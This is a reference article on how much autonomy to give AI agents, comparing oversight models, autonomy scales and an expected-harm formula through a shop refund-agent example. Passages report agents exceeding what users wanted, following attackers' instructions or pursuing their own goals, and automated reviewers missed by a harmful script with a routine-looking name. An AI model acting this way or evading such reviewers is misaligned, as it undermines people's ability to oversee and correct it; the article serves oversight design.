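# Choosing How Much Autonomy to Give an AI Agent, from Human-in-the-Loop to Human-out-of-the-Loop

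## The three oversight models and where they came from

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on other systems. A plain chatbot gives one answer to one question, while an agent can open a record, run a command, read the result and choose its next step based on what it found. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Definitions of an agent differ on borderline cases. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses a checklist in which a system has minimal agency if it pursues an objective, receives information from its environment and can affect that environment. A fully agentic system must also work in repeated cycles, adjust to feedback and have a defined stopping condition.

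Anyone who builds, deploys or assigns tasks to an AI agent has to decide its level of autonomy, which is how much it can do without a person's involvement. The three main terms for describing this are human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. People use them loosely, partly because they come from fields concerned with quite different machines.

### What happens if the person does nothing?

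Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a $400 coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank. The agent opens the order record, compares the complaint with the returns policy and prepares to refund the customer's card. The three oversight models differ in what happens to the money if the person responsible does nothing.

With a human in the loop, the agent does not act until a person approves the action. For example, if a shop's agent proposes a 400-dollar refund while the clerk who approves refunds is at lunch, the customer waits until the clerk returns.

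With a human on the loop, the action happens unless a person who is watching stops it. The shop might show each pending refund on the clerk's screen for ten minutes, then pay it unless the clerk cancels.

When the human is out of the loop, no one is in a position to approve or stop the agent's action at the time. An agent handling a payment, for example, pays at once. A manager may read the log later and may even recover the money, but can't prevent the payment.

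The test depends on what happens by default, whatever the buttons on the screen are called. If a request with an "Approve" button goes through by itself after an hour, the person is on the loop at most. If nobody is assigned to watch a "Stop" button, the human is out of the loop. The test does not show whether the clerk would recognise a false claim, and it does not mean that waiting is always the safe choice. Delaying a refund makes the customer wait a day, but if an agent must wait for approval before freezing a stolen gift card, the thief can keep spending.

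### Undersea robots and the ten levels

The "loop" is a control loop, in which a machine senses current conditions, chooses a response, acts, and senses again. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase "human in the loop", as people now apply it to agents, to three fields. In aviation, the person must prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises a consequential action; and in machine learning, the person's input trains the model.

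The aviation lineage grew out of the idea of supervisory control, in which a person hands work to a machine, monitors it and steps in from time to time. A pilot using autopilot is a familiar example, and researchers have warned since at least 1983 that attention and skill decline in that role. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied supervisory control for remotely operated underwater vehicles. Human divers were reaching their limits of depth and safety, and no robot could yet do one-off seabed jobs on its own, so it made sense to give a computer part of the work. In a related project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, T. L. Brooks was building a mechanical arm that could take a nut off a bolt and drop it in a box by following a stored list of commands. The operator started the list with one button and could stop it with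 another, or take control by pulling on the stick. The arm carried on unless the operator intervened, an arrangement now called human-on-the-loop.

Sheridan explains in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the pair intended their best-known contribution, a scale of ten levels of automation, to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Their original table ran to three pages, and most writers cite a condensed version, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues reproduce in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). The table below paraphrases that version and adds the do-nothing test in the last column.

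| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | Nothing happens |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options (2), a short list (3) or one suggestion (4) | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | Nothing happens: human-in-the-loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action happens: human-on-the-loop, if someone is watching |
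| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened: human-out-of-the-loop |
| 8 and 9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request (8) or only if it decides to (9) | As at level 7 |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | As at level 7 |

By the test, only two boundaries between the ten levels matter for a single action, the one just below level 6 and the one just above it. At level 1 the person works without help, and at levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options but changes nothing itself. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards, which is still useful. If the shop learns that the agent has paid 400 dollars, it cannot stop that payment, but it may stop the next one.

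Johnson and colleagues object that the levels do not form a true ladder. At level 3 the computer only narrows the choice, but this gives it a good deal of power if the person has no other way of knowing what the options were. A refund agent that offers the clerk "full refund" or "refund plus voucher", and leaves out "ask for a photograph", has made much of the decision even though the clerk formally makes the choice. Johnson and colleagues also point out that the original table listed the person's functions beside the computer's, with arrows showing the dependencies between them. The condensed list dropped the person's column, so it gives little help in working out what the clerk needs to see before approving anything. Yet Sheridan and Verplank themselves expected that as computers took over some human functions, the demands on others would grow.

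### Four stages that can have different levels

Two decades later, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can set each stage anywhere between manual and automatic, so one system can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another.

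For the 400-dollar refund, acquisition means fetching the order and the customer's message, and analysis means comparing them with the returns policy. The agent then selects "refund in full", and a call to the payment system carries that out. One shop could automate the first three stages completely and hold the fourth for a clerk. Another could have a clerk investigate and decide, and use software only to send the money. In both shops the payment waits for a person, so both pass as human-in-the-loop. But the clerk in the first shop judges a case that the agent has assembled and interpreted. The do-nothing test covers only the last stage, so it can give the same result for two arrangements in which the person knows very different things about the case.

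### Three classes of weapon

The three-way split is plainest in the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2012 Bonnie Docherty, in a report for Human Rights Watch, sorted weapons by whether a human must start the action, may abort it, or plays no part. In November of that year the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines three classes:

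- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

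The US Congressional Research Service (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons with "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons with "on the loop", and autonomous weapons with "out of the loop". The match is close but not exact, because the directive counts supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. Supervision can still reduce the review a weapon needs. Senior officials must generally approve autonomous systems before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous systems are exempt, and so are supervised ones in certain defensive uses against materiel, such as protecting a crewed ship from a salvo of missiles.

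The classification depends only on who chooses the target. The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because an operator chooses the target, even though the missiles home in on it by themselves after launch. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior reviewers check that a design allows for it, but it does not require a human in the loop. Its vocabulary is now used for software agents, but it excludes cyberspace capabilities, so nobody should read it as a rule for those agents.

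The vocabulary may be about to change. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 revision kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, want the new text to cover the software that chooses targets and directs drones as well as the drones themselves. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) makes a narrower complaint, that people routinely confuse the existing classes, which could be dangerous in the field. The definitions above come from the January 2023 text, so they are worth checking against any reissued version.

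### People who train the model

In machine learning, "human in the loop" has instead meant that people label data, rate outputs or correct mistakes, and engineers use the results to improve a model. The loop is the training loop, so if the person does nothing, the model doesn't improve, but no action is left waiting for approval.

One definition now covers both senses. Mitchell and colleagues describe human-in-the-loop as an approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. Someone could meet that description without the power to prevent anything. A shop employee who grades last week's refund conversations so that the developer can retrain the agent is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but the 400 dollars went out days ago. When a vendor promises a human in the loop, the buyer should ask whether that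 person acts before or after the payment. Sometimes a clerk's approvals and refusals both control payments and help train the agent, because the developer can also use them as training data.

### Autonomy, capability and permissions

Johnson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is how far a machine can operate without outside help, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. They illustrate the first with a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean a room unaided, and the second with the Mars rover, which NASA's engineers controlled tightly. A simple machine can have much more freedom than a sophisticated one.

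An agent's capability, level of autonomy and permissions are separate properties. Capability is what the agent can do well. Level of autonomy is how far it can act without a person's involvement. Permissions are what it is technically able to reach and change, regardless of who approves its actions. The shop could buy the most capable model available and let it only draft replies for a clerk to send. It could also connect a crude script to the payment system and let it refund, unsupervised, every customer whose message contains the word "broken". The script has low capability and high autonomy, and it is more likely than the model to lose the shop money.

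An agent's autonomy and permissions can also vary independently. A shop's agent that answers questions about delivery dates with no person involved, but can only read the order database, has high autonomy and low permissions. An agent that can pay any sum from the shop's main account, but needs a manager's approval for each payment, has low autonomy and high permissions. Liu and colleagues score agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, with separate scores for autonomy, action authority (from read-only access to full power to execute transactions) and system reach (from one internal system to outside parties). But a score of 3 on any dimension puts an agent in the top risk tier, so both of the shop's agents would be placed there, the first for its autonomy and the second for its action authority. A deployer who saw only the tier would not know whether to add a reviewer or reduce the agent's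 access.

Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, makes a related criticism of the ten-level scale, on which more automation appears to mean less human control. He treats automation and human control as separate axes and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. The refund agent that does all the preparation and leaves the payment to a clerk is a modest attempt to do this. How much control the clerk has in practice depends on whether she can judge the case in front of her, which can't be determined from a two-axis chart.

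### One decision, thousands of actions

The title of Sheridan and Verplank's table limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", a restriction that later users mostly forgot. Johnson and colleagues show that without it, an observer can make almost any machine count as fully autonomous by defining the task narrowly enough, or almost none by defining it broadly enough. The driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a US military research competition, were meant to complete a course without human help, but they might have been far from autonomous at fetching groceries.

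The three oversight models are discrete because each describes the default for a single action: it waits for a person's approval, proceeds while a person can stop it, or proceeds with nobody there. But an agent takes many actions, and they may not all have the same default. Say the refund agent serves 1,000 customers a day and makes six tool calls for each, and the shop requires approval only for refunds above $200, which come up 40 times a day. A person then approves 40 of the agent's 6,000 actions, less than 1%. The shop can truthfully claim a human in the loop for large refunds, but the phrase has no clear meaning for the agent as a whole. This is one reason researchers have proposed newer scales for AI agents.

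It also matters whether a person approves whole tasks or individual actions. A manager who types "clear the refund backlog" has approved a task, but the 300 payments that follow may each go out with no one in a position to stop them, much as a missile flies on after the operator has picked its target. Even where a clerk approves each large payment, the actions leading up to it usually run unchecked. If the agent opened the wrong customer's order four steps earlier, the clerk sees a normal-looking request for 400 dollars with a real order number.

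## Finding where an agent sits between the three models

Each of an agent's actions can have its own default, so the agent as a whole can sit almost anywhere between waiting for approval on every action and waiting on none. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) likewise points out that adding a fixed approval step lowers the agent's autonomy only at that step.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop differ in kind rather than by degree. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises their reasoning: a person in the loop is part of the process, which produces nothing without them, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. This is right about a single action, but an agent takes many actions, and the share handled under each model can vary by degree.

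The first step in placing an agent is to list what its permissions let it do. A single trial run may not show everything on that list, because agents vary from run to run. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a shop's agent that sometimes confirms that a return has arrived, restocks the item and refunds the customer, and sometimes only refunds the customer. Someone who watched only the second kind of run would leave confirming the return and restocking the item off the list.

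### Seven things to check

The first is the share of actions that need a person's approval, which depends heavily on the denominator. Lassiter and Bent list two measures of how often a supervisor steps in, one per task and one per step. If the refund agent serves 1,000 customers and makes 6,000 tool calls a day, and 40 large refunds need approval, the share is 4% per task and 0.7% per step. If those 40 refunds average $400, and the agent also pays 500 smaller ones averaging $40, the clerk approves 44% of the money. All three figures are correct, so a buyer should ask which one a vendor is quoting.

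The next question is whether the person approves plans or single commands. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, explains that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command, while someone who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. For example, a manager who approves the plan "refund everyone affected by the cracked tanks" will not notice that the agent has typed $4,000 instead of $400.

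The timing of the review also matters. Review before an action can prevent it, and review during a long task can stop the rest. Review afterwards can only repair the damage, and if the action is irreversible, the person has merely been notified and has no control over it. Safin and Balta stress that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, not on who approves it. The shop can correct a wrong note on an order in seconds, but it may never recover $400 from a stranger's card.

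Finding out what an agent does when nobody replies means checking its settings, because a mode's name can be misleading. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, has a mode called "always", in which an agent asks for a person's input after every step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may carry on after a delay. The person is then on the loop at most, although "always" suggests they are in it.

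The information reviewers see and the changes they can make matter as much as having an approval button. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025. Ten gave detailed traces of the agent's actions, and six gave only summarised reasoning. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents has one mode in which the reviewer only confirms or refuses a proposed action, and another in which they can change the details or add context first. In the first mode, a clerk who thinks a customer deserves $150 of the $400 can only approve the whole sum or refuse it.

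The sixth check is how long a review takes, and arithmetic is often enough to check it. At three minutes each, 40 refunds take the clerk two hours a day. If the shop lowers its threshold so that 400 refunds need approval but gives her the same two hours, she has 18 seconds for each, too little to open the photograph and the order history. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each decision the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it degrades into rubber-stamping as volume grows.

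Finally, where an agent sits depends on whether its reviewer is a person. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that hands final approval to a separate reviewer agent. An automated reviewer may stop many bad actions, but if only models check an action, the human is out of the loop.

### The refund agent's eight actions

Suppose a vendor sells the shop a refund agent that it describes as "human-in-the-loop". The shop's manager lists what the agent can do, counts 6,000 tool calls on a normal day, and reads the settings for each type of action.

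| Action | Times a day | What the settings do | Where the human is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read order and customer records | 3,000 | Run it at once | Out of the loop |
| Email the customer | 1,500 | Run it at once | Out of the loop |
| Update an order or stock record | 780 | Run it at once; a manager reads the log next morning | Out of the loop |
| Refund $200 or less | 500 | Run it at once | Out of the loop |
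| Issue a goodwill voucher | 110 | Show it to the clerk for ten minutes, then send it | On the loop, while the clerk is watching |
| Change the delivery address for a replacement | 50 | Let a second AI model approve or block it | Out of the loop |
| Refund more than $200 | 40 | Hold it until the clerk approves | In the loop |
| Block an account for suspected fraud | 20 | Ask the clerk, then go ahead after an hour without an answer | On the loop at most |

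The vendor's description is true of only one row. A person is in the loop for 40 of the 6,000 actions, on the loop for 130 at most, and out of the loop for the other 5,830, or 97%. Half of the 6,000 actions are reads, which change nothing. Of the remaining actions, 94% still go ahead with nobody in a position to stop them.

This doesn't make the settings bad, since nobody would want a clerk to approve 3,000 record look-ups. But the manager can use the table to see which settings need a closer look. For example, a thief who gets the agent to change a delivery address receives a new coffee machine, and no person sees the change before it is made. The voucher row depends on working hours. If the clerk leaves at five and the agent works all night, the human is out of the loop for every voucher after five.

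Placing actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up across them. The agent could refund the $400 machine in two payments of $200, and neither would reach the clerk. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty with agents, which produce streams of small, low-stakes actions whose combined consequences can be severe. So the manager should also check whether the $200 limit applies to each payment, each order or each customer.

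### Nominal and effective oversight

Everything in that table is nominal oversight, meaning the oversight that the settings or policy describe. Effective oversight is what would actually stop a harmful action. An agent can have full nominal oversight and no effective oversight. If the clerk approves all 40 large refunds without reading them, she is still in the loop by the do-nothing test, since no money moves until she clicks. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* takes the strict view that an approval step provides no oversight if people approve out of habit.

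*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), from researchers at a 2025 seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, defines oversight as effective when it "reduces occurrence and severity of harms", including harms that the human intervention itself introduces. This standard is demanding because a deployer cannot check it by reading settings. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends testing whether a person detects a planted error. For example, the shop could add ten false claims to a month of large refund claims and count how many the clerk refuses.

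The same gap exists for stopping an agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of the 30 products they studied, and none for four products that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A clerk who has to shut down the whole refund service to cancel one wrong voucher will probably let it go through. The index is based on public documents and the companies' own comments, not on product tests, so it too describes nominal oversight.

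More approvals do not necessarily make oversight more effective. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put 450 people in a text chat where an agent spoke for them and might reveal things they wanted kept private. Some participants approved every message, some could only watch, and some approved only the messages that a separate model had flagged as sensitive. The third group felt more in control than the group that approved every message, and was better at identifying leaks. All the groups saw the same kind of sensitivity warning, so the warning alone does not explain the difference.

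The result suggests that well-chosen interruptions can focus attention, but it comes from one short session in which people were guarding their own secrets. A clerk who guards her employer's money all year may behave differently. The arrangement also depends on the flagging model, because any message it wrongly passes is sent without approval.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out the most widely used scale for AI agents, which ranks them by what is left for the user to do. It has five levels, each named after the user's role. The last column below applies the levels to the shop.

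| Level and role | The user's controls | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Directs all the work; the agent helps on request and carries out its own suggestions only after approval | The clerk handles the claim and asks the agent to find the returns policy |
| 2, collaborator | Edits the plan and the agent's work, shares out tasks, and can take over at any time | The clerk and the agent split the backlog, and she takes over a claim halfway through |
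| 3, consultant | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may have no way to take over directly | The agent works through the claims and asks how strict to be about late returns |
| 4, approver | Resolves blockers, supplies passwords and signs off consequential actions, which the user can specify in advance | The agent pays small refunds and asks for a yes or no on large ones |
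| 5, observer | Reads activity logs and can press an emergency off-switch | The agent pays everything; the manager can only watch or shut it down |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is easy to miss, because the agent stops to ask the user at both. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent writes a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3, it might ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it has already picked a format and asks only for confirmation.

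These levels do not match the three oversight models. A level-4 agent has a human in the loop for the actions that need sign-off and out of the loop for nearly everything else. No level corresponds to a veto window, such as the ten minutes the clerk has to cancel a voucher. Since Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, a level-4 system could have an AI approver and involve no people.

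Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They describe five agents with different levels of autonomy but the same model, tools, environment and request. If they are right, a model's capability alone can't justify a high level of autonomy, because someone chose that level and could have chosen another.

The argument holds best where a fixed rule makes the agent stop. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, a pause that always happens at a set step, from an escalation, which the agent starts when it judges that it should not go on alone. The $200 limit is a checkpoint, and it works the same way however capable the model is. "Ask the clerk if the claim looks odd" is an escalation, and it fails if the model can't recognise an odd claim. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent emails, ran commands and managed files but could not reliably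 recognise when a task was beyond them. When an agent decides for itself when to ask, its level of autonomy in practice depends partly on its capability.

### One agent, several labels

Other scales rank agents by different criteria. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation into six grades, from A.0, where the system can act only as a person dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a five-point scale for financial institutions. Its second point, "Human-on-the-Loop", covers actions that execute after a timeout, which is how the do-nothing test would classify them too.

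In 2023, Morris and colleagues published an older scale as part of a scheme for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence. Its levels name the role of the AI, from "tool" to "agent". Morris and colleagues assumed that higher levels would become available as capability grew, a link that Feng and colleagues later aimed to loosen. A fourth scale, by Mirsky (2025), is based partly on whether an agent can recognise its limits and hand over to a person.

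On a plain reading of each definition, the refund agent gets these labels:

| Scale | What it ranks | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 4 of 5, "approver" |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much the system does independently | A.3, "intermediate autonomy" |
| Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj | How much people review | 4 of 5, exceptions escalated and routine actions unreviewed |
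| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 4 of 5, "expert" |
| Mirsky | Among other things, whether the agent knows when to hand over | 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, if only the fixed limits make it stop |

The rows all describe the same agent. Mirsky's level 2 could reassure a buyer who thinks it means the agent does little on its own, but the rating partly reflects a defect. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* are also at level 2, even though they have access to email and the command line.

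Papers can use the same term or level number to mean different, even opposite, things. "Consultant" is the user's role at Feng and colleagues' level 3, but the AI's role at Morris and colleagues' level 2. At Feng and colleagues' level 5, the observer can only switch the agent off, but in Safin and Balta's adaptation of those levels, the human at level 5 monitors the agent and can intervene. The meaning of "human-in-the-loop" also varies. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the term to systems in which agents make most routine decisions and people handle exceptions.

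Commercial products also span several levels. Staufer and colleagues, using Feng and colleagues' scale, placed OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, ranged from level 1 to 3 during setup and reached level 5 once an agent was running. Breeze required approval for actions by default, but an agent that started automatically, for example when a record changed, could run in the background without approval. A deployer who tested such an agent by hand and then connected it to a trigger could move it from human-in-the-loop to human-out-of-the-loop without noticing.

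### Attempts to measure autonomy

One way to assess an agent's autonomy without relying on labels is to read its source code. Three researchers on Cihon and colleagues' team did this for ten applications built with AutoGen, without running them. They scored each application low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it could take, its environment, how its agents interacted, human involvement, and how visible its activity was. Seven of the ten got the high-autonomy score for human involvement, which is reserved for agents that never consult the user. The team also found that most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, so the people who choose those defaults set the level of autonomy for many agents at once.

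The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for the range of possible actions, partly because developers can add their own tools. The method requires few resources and would reveal an automatic reply behind an "always" setting, but it cannot show whether a person is present to respond. Cihon and colleagues could not settle whether an agent that needs approval for each mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several searches. They suggested that the answer might depend on what the approved actions do.

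Feng and colleagues propose assisted evaluation, a test that does run the agent. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the required success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4, then gives feedback, as at level 3, and so on until the agent succeeds. The agent's level is the one with the least user involvement at which it succeeds.

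This is a sketch without results, and it is somewhat at odds with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate. An incompetent refund agent that can pay anyone without asking would fail the first round and be rated level 3 or lower because it needs help to do the job well, even though nothing would stop it from paying the wrong people. Judging risk requires knowing what the agent can do when no one is helping it, and its settings are a better guide to that than its success rate.

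The same researchers want an outside organization to issue autonomy certificates. A developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that it operates at a given level and no higher. The organization would run private tests, then certify a maximum level for that agent with those tools in that environment. A new tool or environment would require renewal. The shop could learn from a certificate that its agent will stop for approval at some point, but not which actions it will stop for.

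Several writers object to rating an agent with a single number. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer a profile with four parts: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is), the complexity of its goals, and the range of tasks it can handle. Osmani, writing about coding agents, argues that a single scale mixes up how far a person lets one agent go with how many agents that person can coordinate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that a single autonomy score is unnecessary and calls instead for evidence that people keep control as an agent's powers grow.

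If the shop's manager raises the approval threshold from $200 to $2,000, the clerk may go from 40 approvals a day to none, and the $400 coffee machine would no longer come to her for approval. Yet the agent would still be at level 4 and A.3, and the vendor could still call it human-in-the-loop.

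## How the level of autonomy changes the expected harm

Raising the refund agent's approval threshold from $200 to $2,000 doesn't change its autonomy label, but it may cost the shop more money. To compare the two settings, the manager must estimate the harm under each. Risk usually means likelihood times severity, and Lassiter and Bent define it for agents as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Dividing that product further is useful because approvals, permissions and backups each affect a different part of it.

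### A formula for expected harm

Expected harm = N × p × (1 − g·c) × (1 − m) × S

In the formula, expected harm is the number of the agent's harmful actions that no reviewer stops and no one undoes in time, multiplied by their average damage.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the shop | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Number of actions | 10,000 tool calls, less than two days' work | The workload, and how long the agent runs without waiting |
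| p | Share of actions that are harmful | Refunds on false claims, or to the wrong customer | The AI model, the task, what the agent reads, and its permissions |
| g | Share of harmful actions sent to a reviewer | The bad refunds that exceed the $200 limit | The level of autonomy, if the reviewer is a person |
| c | Catch rate: the share of those that the reviewer stops | The bad refunds that the clerk refuses | Who or what reviews, with what information and how much time |
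| m | Share of the remaining harmful actions that someone undoes before the harm is complete | Payments that the shop cancels before they reach the card | Backups, delays, and whether anyone notices |
| S | Average severity of a harmful action | $400 | Permissions, such as the largest payment allowed |

The quantity g is a share of the harmful actions, not of all actions. The clerk sees only 40 of the agent's 6,000 daily actions, but if 60% of harmful actions are large refunds, g is 60%.

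The formula is this reference's illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real deployment. It assumes errors are independent, so the chance of catching or undoing a harmful action does not depend on its severity or on what else has gone wrong. It also leaves out the drawbacks of review, such as the clerk's time, the customer's wait and the harmless actions that a reviewer wrongly refuses.

A further assumption is that there is only one kind of harm. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a similar formula from how banks estimate loan losses. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning the money, records or systems within its reach. But they see no defensible way to convert exposed customer records into dollars, or dollars into rule breaches. A shop that worries about both lost money and leaked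 addresses should therefore apply the formula separately to each.

### Ten harmful actions under different settings

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions and an invented 0.1% of them, or ten, are harmful. The catch rates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated reviewer stopped 89%. Those were a coding agent's commands, so a clerk reading refund claims might catch a larger or smaller share of the harmful actions.

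| Setting | Calculation | Harmful actions that take full effect | Loss at $400 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, nothing undone | 10 | 10 | $4,000 |
| People approve every action | 10 × (1 − 0.136) | 8.64 | $3,456 |
| An automated reviewer checks every action | 10 × (1 − 0.89) | 1.1 | $440 |
| No review, but 80% undone in time | 10 × (1 − 0.8) | 2 | $800 |
| People approve every action, and 80% undone in time | 10 × (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.8) | 1.73 | $691 |

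The expected harm is more than four times as high in the second row, where a person approves every action, as in the fourth row, where nobody approves anything. At a 13.6% catch rate, people have to review about 7,400 actions to prevent one harmful one. They would need to catch 80% of the harmful actions to do as well as the shop that can undo 80% of them.

The catch rate won't always be 89% either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. On a different set of tests, *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that automated reviewers that judge only the text of a command prevented at most about a quarter of the harm. In one case, the agent ran a harmful script with a routine-looking name. With a catch rate of 25%, the third row would show 7.5 harmful actions instead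 of 1.1.

Even a small expected number of harmful actions can leave a large chance of disaster. If the expected number is 1.1, the chance that at least one gets through is about 67%. The shop can survive a bad $400 refund, but it may not survive the deletion of its only customer database, for which m is zero. The manager should take away the agent's permission to delete the database, which reduces p to zero for that action.

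Nagaraj and Lee prove a stronger claim, that no amount of review or recovery can replace prevention when harm is irreversible. However, their proof assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action. An approval step before a deletion can stop it, so approval reduces the risk of irreversible harm, though it cannot eliminate that risk as long as reviewers miss some harmful actions.

### Which settings move which terms

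The level of autonomy affects g most directly. If the shop stops holding large refunds for the clerk, no one reviews harmful refunds before they are paid. The level of autonomy can also affect N, because an agent that never waits can work all night, and c, because a clerk with fewer requests has more time for each.

Backups and delays determine how much harm the shop can undo, but how much it actually undoes also depends on people. Nagaraj and Lee treat the chance of recovery as the chance that someone detects the harm in time multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. If the shop finds only half of its wrong refunds on the same day and can reverse 90% of those, m is 45%. Removing the people who would have noticed a problem can therefore lower m even if every backup stays in place.

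Permissions mainly affect S, but they can also reduce p by making some harmful actions impossible. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for scoring agents' actions, separates the intensity of a harm from its scale. A leaked password is equally sensitive whether one person or a thousand receive it, but the scale differs. A cap on each payment limits the scale of a wrong refund regardless of who approves it. The framework also distinguishes technical reversal from practical reversal. For example, the shop can delete its copy of an email, but that doesn't undo the harm once the customer has read it.

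*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers AI systems that write, defend and test software, ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". The figures above fit that ranking. Being able to undo 80% of harmful actions cuts the harm by four-fifths, while human approval at the measured catch rate cuts it by about a seventh.

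### Risks that grow as people step back

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and do more than the user would approve, misjudge what an action affects, follow an attacker's instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. Removing human approval takes away a chance to stop the action, though it doesn't make any of these causes more likely on a given step.

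Uncaught mistakes become more likely as the agent takes more steps between reviews. Nagaraj and Lee give the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance at each step. If h is 0.1%, the chance is about 1% after 10 steps, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues had already warned in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, that rare errors can make failure likely over a long sequence of actions.

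Some errors also cause further errors. Suppose the refund agent misreads a supplier's notice and marks every coffee machine in the stock record as faulty. Each later refund will look correct because it agrees with the record. A person who stopped the first step would prevent all of these refunds, but reading the log the next morning would be too late to stop the night's payments. Errors like this do more damage when the system acts quickly. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a faulty software update, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. When errors spread this way, the formula's assumption of independence fails, and the ten harmful actions may all come from one error.

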